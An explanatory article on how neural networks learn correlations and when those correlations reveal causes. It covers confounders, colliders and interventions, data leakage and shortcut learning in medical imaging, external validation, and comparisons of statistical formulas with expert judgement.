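# Interpreting correlations learned by neural networks, and when they reveal causes

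## What a neural network learns from data, and what makes something a cause

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers on past examples, such as patient records with a known diagnosis, until the function's output comes close to the recorded answer. The network then predicts answers for new cases using correlations, which are regularities that let one quantity carry information about another. Specialists already know many of these correlations, but occasionally a network picks up one that nobody had noticed, which makes the network scientifically interesting as well as useful.

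The network, though, outputs a prediction without an explanation. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that deep networks (networks with many layers) often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. His leading example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Anyone who hopes to learn from such a network has to work out which pattern it found, and then whether that pattern reflects a cause. Both tasks require understanding how a network computes, what training pushes it towards, and what "cause" means.

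### From features to a prediction

The input variables of a network are its features: a patient's age, say, or the brightness of one pixel. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, build the network up from one small calculation, the unit. A unit multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds the results together, and adds one further number, the bias:

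z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

It then puts z through a fixed non-linear function. One common choice, the ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Another, the sigmoid, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the result can serve as a probability. In the textbook's worked example, a unit has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5, and the features are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. This makes z equal to 0.87, which the sigmoid turns into 0.70.

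Units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the features and the final output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. Without the non-linear function, stacking layers would not let the network compute anything that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The computer then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process many times, without anyone having to specify which features matter.

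A network with enough weights can also reduce its loss by memorising the training examples, which doesn't help with new cases. Researchers therefore keep some cases out of training and measure performance only on these held-out data. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) trained twelve prediction algorithms on hospital records from two databases and tested them on patients absent from the training set. A method based on decision trees performed best in every setting, ahead of all the neural networks. A neural network is therefore not always the best way to find patterns in records that fit in a table.

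Their score was the AUC (some papers write AUROC), the usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes. *powerROC* (2025), which describes a tool for planning such studies, defines it as how often the model gives a higher risk to a person who had the outcome than to a person who did not. Suppose two patients with a disease receive scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy people receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model correctly orders five of the six pairs of one patient and one healthy person, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

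The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model halved every risk it reported, its AUC would stay the same, although the risks would now be badly wrong. For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) accepts that the AUC "does not tell the full story". The AUC does show whether the features carry any information about the outcome, which is the first thing to establish here.

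### Why any informative feature will do

Imagine a network that predicts storms in a town from a single feature, whether the town hall barometer reads low or high. Suppose that storms followed on half of the days with a low reading. The network receives the same input on every day with a low reading, so it has to give the same output on all of them. Which output minimizes the loss?

Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives the answer for the common losses. Take squared error first, the square of the gap between outcome and prediction. Write E[Y | x] for the average outcome Y among all cases with features x. If the network outputs the number a for those cases, its average loss on them is

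E[(Y − a)² | x] = E[Y² | x] − 2a·E[Y | x] + a²

The slope of this expression in a is −2·E[Y | x] + 2a, which is zero only when a = E[Y | x]. So the best possible output is the average outcome given the features.

Log loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, charges −log(a) when the event happens and −log(1 − a) when it does not. If p is the true probability of the event given x, the average charge is −p·log(a) − (1 − p)·log(1 − a). Its slope is zero only at a = p. Under either loss the ideal network answers 0.5 on low-barometer days. (The choice of loss does matter in general. Absolute error, for instance, leads to the median outcome and not the average.)

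A real network only approximates this ideal. The proof in *Uncertainty Prediction Neural Network (UpNet)* (2024), a paper on satellite measurement, assumes a large enough training set and an optimiser that reaches the best weights. Richard and Lippmann proved the corresponding result for classification in 1991, for both squared error and log loss, and *Introducing Conceptual Geological Information into Bayesian Tomographic Imaging* (2022) notes that their result requires the network to have enough weights. Practitioners can rarely verify that training reached the optimum, but training does push the network toward the ideal.

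E[Y | x] does not indicate why x and Y are associated. A feature can lower the loss because it causes the outcome, because the outcome causes it, or because something else causes both. It can also be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one data set for reasons unrelated to what the researcher wants to study. Training treats all of these alike, because a feature's usefulness for prediction depends on whether it adds information that the other features do not supply.

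### How layers combine features

Some features help predict an outcome only in combination with others. For example, a staircase lamp may have one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and be on when exactly one of them is up and off otherwise. This rule is known as exclusive or (XOR). If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, the lamp is on half the time whether the bottom switch is up or down, and the same is true of the top switch. Each switch is therefore uncorrelated with the lamp, even though the two together determine whether it is on.

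A single unit that outputs "on" whenever its weighted sum is above zero cannot reproduce this rule, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. With both switches down the lamp is off, so b ≤ 0. With one switch up it is on, so w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and therefore w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0. But w1 + w2 + b is the weighted sum when both switches are up, so the unit would output "on" when the lamp should be off.

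One hidden layer with two units is enough to fix this. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution that uses ReLU units:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | off |

The unit h1 counts the switches that are up. The unit h2 stays at zero unless both are up, and the output layer uses it to cancel the count in that case. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the hidden layer maps the two "on" cases to the same point, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so a weighted sum can then separate on from off. The textbook sets these weights by hand, but in practice a network has to learn them during training, and later layers can combine the outputs of earlier ones.

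This matters for discovery because many searches for patterns look at one variable at a time. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes the practice in genetics, where a study might measure between 6,000 and 60,000 variables in fewer than 100 patients. Researchers commonly shorten the list before further analysis, and a simple method is to rank each variable by its own correlation with the disease. To show the danger, Guyon and Elisseeff drew clumps of points at the four corners of a square and labelled them by the XOR rule. The two classes overlap completely along either axis but are easy to tell apart when both variables are plotted together. A ranking by individual correlation would discard both variables. In a less extreme example, adding a variable that was useless alone to a useful one improved the separation.

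A network that receives all the variables at once can pick up such a pair without anyone proposing it beforehand, but training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. In a small sample, the network may also pick up spurious pairs, because 6,000 variables form about 18 million pairs, and among 100 patients a great many of those will seem to predict the disease by chance alone.

### What makes something a cause

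The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains why a cause cannot be defined as whatever raises the probability of its effect. Raising a probability works in both directions: if storms are more common after low barometer readings, then low readings are also more common before storms. The definition therefore does not distinguish cause from effect. It also counts the low reading as a cause of the storm, although a drop in air pressure causes both.

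Air pressure is a **confounder** here, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. A confounder can create a correlation between two things that don't affect each other, as with the barometer, or make a real effect look larger than it is. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, mention a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with the holiday sales. The advertisements may well increase sales, but the season would have brought in customers anyway.

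A **mediator** is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. Good nutrition in childhood makes people taller, and tall people are more likely to play basketball, so height mediates between nutrition and basketball. If nutrition affects basketball only through height, it adds nothing to a prediction that already uses height. A network that receives both features can therefore predict just as accurately without using nutrition, even though nutrition is a cause.

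A **collider** is a variable that two others both influence. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a university that admits students either for their ability or for their parents' donations. Ability and parental wealth may be unrelated in the general population but correlated among admitted students, because a student without wealthy parents must have been admitted for ability. Selecting on admission, the collider, creates this correlation. Selecting on a consequence of a collider can do the same. Sex and nutrition both influence height, which in turn influences whether people play basketball, and *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025) shows that looking only at basketball players can make sex and nutrition correlated. A network trained on the university's student records would learn the correlation between wealth and ability, and the correlation would hold up on held-out students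 from the same university, but it would not be a guide to the general population.

An **intervention** sets a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. Pushing the barometer needle down by hand is an intervention. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X is observed to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x. To calculate the second, one removes the influence of X's usual causes on X and leaves the rest of the system as it was.

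Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Let air pressure be low on 20% of days. On those days the barometer reads low 90% of the time and a storm follows 60% of the time. On the other days both figures are 5%, and given the air pressure, the reading and the storm are independent. Low readings then occur on 22% of all days, and low readings followed by a storm on 11%. So

P(storm | reading = low) = 0.11 / 0.22 = 0.50

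P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16

The second figure is just the overall frequency of storms, since a hand on the needle does nothing to the weather.

More records of the same kind would not show whether the needle causes storms. In an imaginary world where the needle controls the air pressure and the pressure controls the storms, the daily records could match those of the real town exactly, because a chain (needle, pressure, storm) and a common cause (pressure acting on needle and storm) imply the same correlations. Ambuehl and colleagues give the general rule, and add that a collider can be distinguished from the other two. A network's loss depends only on the records, so the same network would be the best one in both worlds, even though pushing the needle brings on a storm in only one.

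### Three separate questions

*What predicts the outcome?* This is a question about the data, and performance on held-out cases answers it. The barometer predicts storms.

*What does the network use?* This question is about the particular function a network has learned. Suppose the town hall has two barometers that have always agreed, so both predict storms equally well. One network might put all its weight on the first, another on the second, and a third might split the weight between them. All three would give the same outputs for every day on record, and so have the same AUC, and their outputs would differ only if one of the barometers broke.

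What causes the outcome is a question about the world, and it concerns P(Y | do(X = x)). A barometer does not cause storms. Nutrition influences who plays basketball, whether or not a given network uses it.

The second and third questions are easy to confuse because the usual way to study a network is itself an experiment. A researcher changes one input, holds the others fixed, and watches the output. This can identify a cause of the network's prediction. With the numbers above, switching the input from high to low raises an ideal storm network's predicted risk by 44 percentage points, from about 0.06 to 0.50, but making the same switch on the real barometer does not change the risk of a storm.

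Some papers use the word "causal" for a feature's effect on a model's output, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding about patients or the weather. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats the network itself as a causal system and computes the average effect on its output of setting one feature to a chosen value. It calls the result a causal attribution, an attribution being a number that measures how much a feature contributed to a prediction. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from finding out whether feature A causes feature B in the data. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods for testing whether a particular feature caused a model's decision.

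The two effects agree when chance alone decides the value of X, because no confounder can then link X to the outcome, and P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)). Ambuehl and colleagues cite the American draft lottery, which economists have used to estimate the effects of military service because it separated service from social background. If a well-trained network's only input were the lottery result, changing that input would change the network's prediction by about as much as changing the lottery result would change the actual outcome. Most data sets used to train networks are not randomized in this way. For those, a causal reading requires either an intervention or an adjustment for confounders, and the adjustment rests on assumptions about the world that the network cannot supply.

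## Checking that the predictive pattern is real

A high AUC on held-out cases means little if the training data included those cases or very similar ones, or if one of the features contains the answer. Both are forms of data leakage, in which information that should be unavailable raises the score. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a list of such errors on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

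A model can also score well without leakage by relying on a shortcut. Researchers check for both problems, starting with how they divide the data, because a faulty division makes every later result unreliable.

### Split the data by person and by site

The simplest way to hold out data is to pick cases at random, but this goes wrong when several cases come from one person. One public collection of brain scans contains 3,064 slices showing tumours from 233 patients. With about 13 slices per patient, a random split puts nearly every patient in both the training and test sets, and a network can then do well by matching a test slice to a similar training slice. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 of the 1,600 test images in another collection to these scans, and 192 of the 201 (95.5%) came from a patient who also appeared in that collection's training data.

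Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how much this raises the score by training four networks on the original collection, split in two ways. One split kept each patient's slices together and the other assigned slices at random, with the same number of images and the same mix of tumours. The random split raised balanced accuracy, the average success rate over the three tumour types, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points, even though the networks already scored above 92% and had little room for improvement. For one widely used network, ResNet50, the error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8%. Li and Oluwadare could not determine whether the gain came from the patient's anatomy or from scanner settings that the slices shared, neither of which would help with a new patient.

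Other estimates vary widely. In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that training on one eye of a patient and testing on the other raised the AUC by only 0.012. They also cite older work in which random splits inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% for brain scans and by up to 41% for tissue slides.

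The same problem arises in data that don't involve patients. *Refnd* (2026) tested predictions of how strongly peptides (short chains of amino acids) act against microbes. With a random split, a small neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the measured values, compared with 0.599 for a linear model. When the split kept related sequences together in either the training set or the test set, both correlations fell to about 0.51, and the linear model was slightly ahead. This matters for discovery because a network's lead over a simple model is often the reason to believe that it found a complicated pattern. Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar reversal in political science. Four papers had reported that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, which is a single sigmoid unit. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together,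 and another had used stand-ins for the outcome as features. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better.

Researchers also hold out whole clinics, because if patients from every clinic are on both sides of the split, anything that distinguishes the clinics will help the model on the test set too. This requires data from several clinics, and it misses any shortcut that all of them share. Splitting by person requires reliable patient ID numbers, which are not always available. When Li and Oluwadare removed the letters at the end of the 233 ID numbers in the brain tumour collection, 42 of them matched at least one other. The creator of the collection advised treating the matches as different people, but the original hospital records were not available to confirm that they were.

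### Look for the answer among the features

A careful train-test split does not help if a feature records the outcome. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple models to predict which hospital patients would die before discharge, using only billing codes for the patients' diagnoses from 422,534 admissions. The test set contained later admissions, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Even so, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, higher than published models that used far more of the patient's record.

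The explanation is that hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, so nobody could have used them to predict the death in advance. Cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care were among the codes most strongly associated with death. The mistake is common. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome of the same hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used such codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it.

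Some leaks are harder to recognise. In one of the models, the 17th most important code was for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code would indicate a low risk of death. A researcher who removed only the codes for obviously fatal conditions would have left this one in, and might have reported a puzzling link between eye injuries and survival.

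Leakage can also come from how the label is defined. *Label leakage unmasked* examines models that screen for autism using questionnaire answers, where the label is computed from those same answers. Such a model learns the scoring rule and nothing new about autism.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend finding these leaks by first fixing the moment of prediction, then checking whether the hospital had each feature by that time. Timestamps alone are not enough, because some record when an event happened rather than when someone entered it. The check therefore relies on people who know how the records were created. It also has limited use for images, because nobody has a list of everything the pixels contain.

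### Predict from nuisance variables alone

A nuisance variable, such as the clinic, the X-ray machine or the year, may predict the outcome but is not part of what the researcher wants to study. The check is to train a simple model on these variables alone and see how high it scores.

Suppose a network tries to tell from X-rays which patients avoid beer. There are two clinics of equal size. The first has 70% of the abstainers and 30% of the other patients, and the second has the rest. A network that responds only to the clinic gives everyone at the first clinic a high score and everyone at the second a low one. To find its AUC, pick one abstainer and one other patient at random and count a tie as half:

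| Abstainer's clinic | Other patient's clinic | Share of pairs | Order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | second | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | correct |
| first | first | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | tie |
| second | second | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | tie |
| second | first | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | wrong |

AUC = 0.49 + ½ × (0.21 + 0.21) = 0.70

More generally, if the first clinic has a share p of the abstainers and a smaller share q of the others, the AUC is 0.5 + (p − q)/2. A held-out set from the same two clinics would confirm the 0.70, since there is no data leakage. Measuring the AUC within each clinic would expose the shortcut, because all patients in a clinic receive the same score, which makes the AUC 0.5.

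Nuisance variables can help predict some diagnoses without the image. In *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025), a logistic regression given only a patient's year of birth, sex and the angle of the chest X-ray reached an AUC of 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.72 for fluid around the lungs and 0.60 for pneumonia. If an image network also scores 0.77 for an enlarged heart, that score doesn't establish that the image adds anything to those three variables.

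The equivalent check for systems that answer questions about images is to withhold the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored every image-reading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, using only the wording of the questions and the structure of the benchmark.

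This check covers only recorded nuisance variables. A high baseline also does not prove that the network uses those variables, and some of them, such as age, may be part of the disease's biology.

### Try an outcome that the input should not reveal

Another approach is to train the same kind of network on an outcome that the input could not plausibly reveal. If it succeeds, the data contain shortcuts that could also explain the original network's success on the outcome of interest.

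Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet18, a fairly simple image network, to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project on joint disease. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. (Some news reports called these 63% and 73% accuracy, which is a different measure.) The scores were too high to be chance, but Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the study's conclusion that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

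The X-rays contained much more information than the state of the knee. According to ZME Science's report on the study, networks could identify the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. They could also predict the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year of the image. Earlier the same year, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between centres. Gichoya and colleagues had reported in 2022 that race could be recognised from chest X-rays, a finding that helped make demographic shortcuts a central concern of the field.

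Each of these variables could link a knee to a diet. If men and women differ in how often they avoid beer, for example, a network that can infer sex from a knee image can predict who avoids it better than chance. By the formula above, a single two-way cue would produce an AUC of 0.73 by itself only if its frequency differed by 46 percentage points between abstainers and others. It seems more likely that the network combined several weaker cues, and Hill and colleagues did tie the predictions to several variables.

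They then tried to remove the cues, but this was only "marginally successful", according to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution. When the team removed differences between sites or manufacturers, the networks learned other patterns, and adjusting the images beforehand did not solve the problem. This is to be expected from training, since a network that loses one informative feature can still lower its loss by using the next best one.

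Hill and colleagues note, in a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, that a network's ability to learn the site or the year does not prove that it uses them when trained for another task. If a network can predict beer drinking, that is therefore a reason to doubt a discovery made with the same images, but it does not refute the discovery. Failure would not be fully reassuring either, because the chosen outcome might happen to be spread evenly over the clinics. The best outcome to test is an implausible one that varies between sites, machines and years about as much as the real one.

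### Mask, swap or edit the image

With images, a researcher can also remove the region that should matter. Sourget and colleagues worked with 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital and trained separate networks on whole images, images without the lungs and images showing only the lungs. Even when a black rectangle covered the lungs, the networks' lowest AUC across five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. Networks trained on whole images did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays showing only the lungs.

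Results were more reassuring for photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, while networks given photographs with the disc masked out had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask.

Masking can also mislead. Signs of disease can lie outside the masked area, such as fluid around the lungs. The size of a mask can also reveal the label. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the masks for only one group, either the healthy eyes or those with glaucoma, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. Li and Oluwadare add that a network trained on whole images may respond differently to a masked image simply because it is unlike the training images. Training a new network on masked images avoids this problem, but it shows what information is available, not what the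 original network uses.

Replacing an X-ray with another patient's keeps the image natural. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). One medical system answered yes whatever the image. Four systems did use the image, but when the new X-ray had the opposite label, they kept about half of the answers that had been correct and were now wrong. When the new X-ray had the same label, they changed 18% to 26% of their correct answers, so some changes had nothing to do with the finding in question.

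A more targeted method is to add one disease to an otherwise unchanged image. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents an image generator for this purpose. Radiologists judged 93% of its X-rays realistic, and for the six diseases kept in the study, it added the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. When the team ran existing diagnostic networks on normal X-rays before and after an edit, adding one disease changed every network's predictions for the others. For instance, adding a lung mass raised the predictions of Ark+, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks), by 20 to 58 percentiles for all the findings tested.

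Cooke and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the networks use shortcuts, treating signs of general illness as signs of each disease. But the generator did not always change one thing at a time. When prompted to add fluid in the lungs, it also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases. This is medically reasonable, but a network that detects an enlarged heart in such an image is correct. The retraining results support the shortcut interpretation more strongly. Adding edited images to the training data made the networks less sensitive to unrelated findings and improved their AUC for most diseases, including on data from other hospitals.

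### Look for nuisance variables in the embeddings

The checks so far compare a network's inputs with its outputs, but researchers can also examine its embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes from each image before the final prediction. If a simple model can predict from these numbers which hospital an image came from, the network could use the hospital as a shortcut. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of ten foundation models for tissue slides, in which the embeddings from all but one model predicted the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy.

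An available shortcut may not harm a network's performance, so two studies from 2026 tested whether it does. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) increased the correlation between hospital and diagnosis step by step and found that balanced accuracy fell consistently across models and data sets. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) measured whether embeddings of samples with the same biology from different sources lie closer together than embeddings of samples with different biology from the same source. Across 20 networks, those that scored better on this measure tended to lose less performance to shortcuts.

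Detectors of this kind can raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them, partly on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut. Three detectors reported a shortcut in these embeddings every time. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 detectors used in that test to agree eliminated the false alarms. On one collection of real chest X-rays, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex as a shortcut, but without the three unreliable ones, only 3 to 5 of 10 did. A researcher who runs a single detector should first try it on data with no shortcut.

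### Validate on data from elsewhere

External validation tests the finished network on data from another place, time or population. The researcher fixes the weights and image preparation beforehand and does not adjust them after seeing the results. This is the most demanding of these checks because a shortcut tied to one hospital should stop working at another. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could rely on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes this finding alongside earlier evidence that pneumonia detection varies substantially between hospital systems.

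How well a network appears to transfer depends on which external data it is tested on. Cooke and colleagues report results for a network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC for detecting an enlarged heart was 0.91 on NIH data and 0.89 on a Spanish collection, but 0.76 and 0.73 on two other collections. Testing it only on the Spanish data would have suggested that it transferred well. Leakage may explain part of the gap between the NIH score and the others. Cooke and colleagues warn that the NIH score is probably too high because the network's original training data followed a different split.

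The AUC can fall at a new hospital even if the network used no shortcut, because the hospital may define the disease differently or treat a different mix of patients. A shortcut can also survive external validation if the new hospital's images contain it too. For example, hospitals everywhere often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 in images with drains and 0.77 in images without. Another study found the same pattern in data from a second source.

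Comparing a model's performance on cases with and without the suspected cue can reveal whether the model relies on it, provided the cue is recorded correctly. Pedersen and colleagues made this comparison for MedCLIP, a medical foundation model, and found a much smaller gap (0.84 with drains, 0.81 without). But when they inspected five images marked as having no drain, they found drains in three.

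### When a shortcut reflects a real difference

These shortcuts all rely on real correlations. Patients with drains are more likely to have had a collapsed lung, and clinics differ in the patients they treat. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out that a strong shortcut implies a large difference in how common the disease is between groups. That difference is useful for some purposes. For example, a health service that wants to know where to expect more cases can reasonably use the clinic as a feature.

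The researcher with the knee X-rays instead wants to know whether something in the joint is related to diet. In the two-clinic example, the AUC of 0.70 correctly describes how well the network separates abstainers from others across both clinics, but the researcher needs the AUC within each clinic, which is 0.50. If the AUC within each clinic had also been 0.70, the clinic could not explain the pattern, and the next explanations to check would be the patient's sex and age, the machine, and the year of the image.

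## Comparing the network's predictions with human judgement

A pattern that passes these checks may still be one that specialists already know. The researcher can learn more by comparing the network's predictions with those of people who make the same predictions in their work, such as radiologists or judges. If the specialists do just as well, the network may have learned only what they know. If the network does better, it may have found something new, or it may be using familiar signs more consistently than people do.

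Three comparisons help to separate these possibilities, and the result of one does not settle the others. The first is whether the network or a person predicts better alone. The second is whether people decide better with the network's help than without it, which is usually what a hospital or a court needs to know. The third, and the most informative for discovering new patterns, is whether the network predicts better than a simple formula that uses only features specialists already consider important. A network that predicts better than doctors but no better than the formula has probably not found a new pattern.

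### Conditions for a fair comparison

The network and the human judges should predict the same outcome for the same cases, and the researcher should score them in the same way. A 1928 study of parole in Illinois shows what can go wrong when the cases differ. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable or unfavourable for each prisoner. Two prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychologist Paul Meehl later compared the results, in a passage quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. But the psychiatrists could call a case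 doubtful and make no prediction, while the count covered every prisoner, so even the psychiatrists' better figures probably come from easier cases.

The researcher should also state what information the experts and the network each had. A comparison can still be useful when one side had more information, as long as we know which side. If the experts see everything the network uses and more, but still predict less accurately, a lack of information cannot explain the result. If they predict more accurately, the extra information might be the reason.

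The people compared with the network should also work under realistic conditions. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of AI systems that read mammograms (breast X-rays). In studies where radiologists read a set of images for research, the AI had an average AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. When the AI was compared with radiologists' original readings from routine screening, the two performed about equally well. Radiologists may read research sets differently, because these often contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does and no patient depends on the answer. But comparisons with routine readings can be biased against the AI, because women whom the radiologists cleared usually had no biopsy. If the AI flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, the cancer may be missing from the records and the AI's correct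 answer may be counted as a false positive.

### Simple formulas against experts

Psychologists compared statistical predictions with clinicians' judgements long before neural networks were in common use. Meehl reviewed these comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Pollock quotes him as finding 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and reporting that in all but one the statistical prediction was about as good as the clinician's or better. Nearly all the studies concerned success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from severe mental illness.

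In one of these studies, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first grades of 162 new students. A clerk predicted the same grades by putting two numbers, the student's rank at school and an aptitude test score, into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The equation's predictions were about as accurate as the counsellors' for women and somewhat more accurate for men.

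*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises a later and much larger body of evidence. This is a meta-analysis combining 136 studies of health and human behaviour, which Grove, Zald and colleagues published in full in 2000. A study counted as a win for the formula or the clinician only if the difference in accuracy was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the two roughly tied in 64, and the clinician did better in 8. In most of those 8, the clinician had more information than the formula, and the formula never had more.

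Grove and Meehl also count ties in the formula's favour, because it is usually cheaper. Lower cost is a reasonable argument for using the formula, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no obvious feature in common, and neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how well clinicians did.

The winning formulas were mostly simple, and weighted sums gave the best results. Excluding one unusually large study, formulas that allowed one variable to change the effect of another were correct only about two percentage points more often than those that did not. In these studies, formulas usually did at least as well as people without capturing any complicated pattern.

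### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining that information into an overall judgement. It cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded specific features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the features they had recorded did.

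A formula can even improve on an expert without learning from any outcomes. The researcher fits a weighted sum to the expert's own predictions and then uses the sum in the expert's place. Dawes calls this bootstrapping, a word that statisticians now mostly use for something else. To see why it can work, write the judge's prediction J as the model's prediction M plus a deviation e:

J = M + e

The deviation includes everything that makes the judge treat similar cases differently, such as tiredness or the previous case. Fitting the model makes e uncorrelated with M. If e is also uncorrelated with the outcome Y, then

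corr(J, Y) = corr(M, Y) × sd(M) / sd(J)

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The deviations make J more spread out than M, so the last fraction is below 1 and the judge predicts less well than the model. If the fraction is 0.8 and the model's correlation with the outcome is 0.50, the judge's is 0.40.

Dawes compared such models with two cruder kinds of formula. The first gave each variable a random weight, fixing only whether it counted for or against the outcome. The second put all variables on a common scale and weighted them equally. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, averaged where there were several judges or random formulas.

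| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

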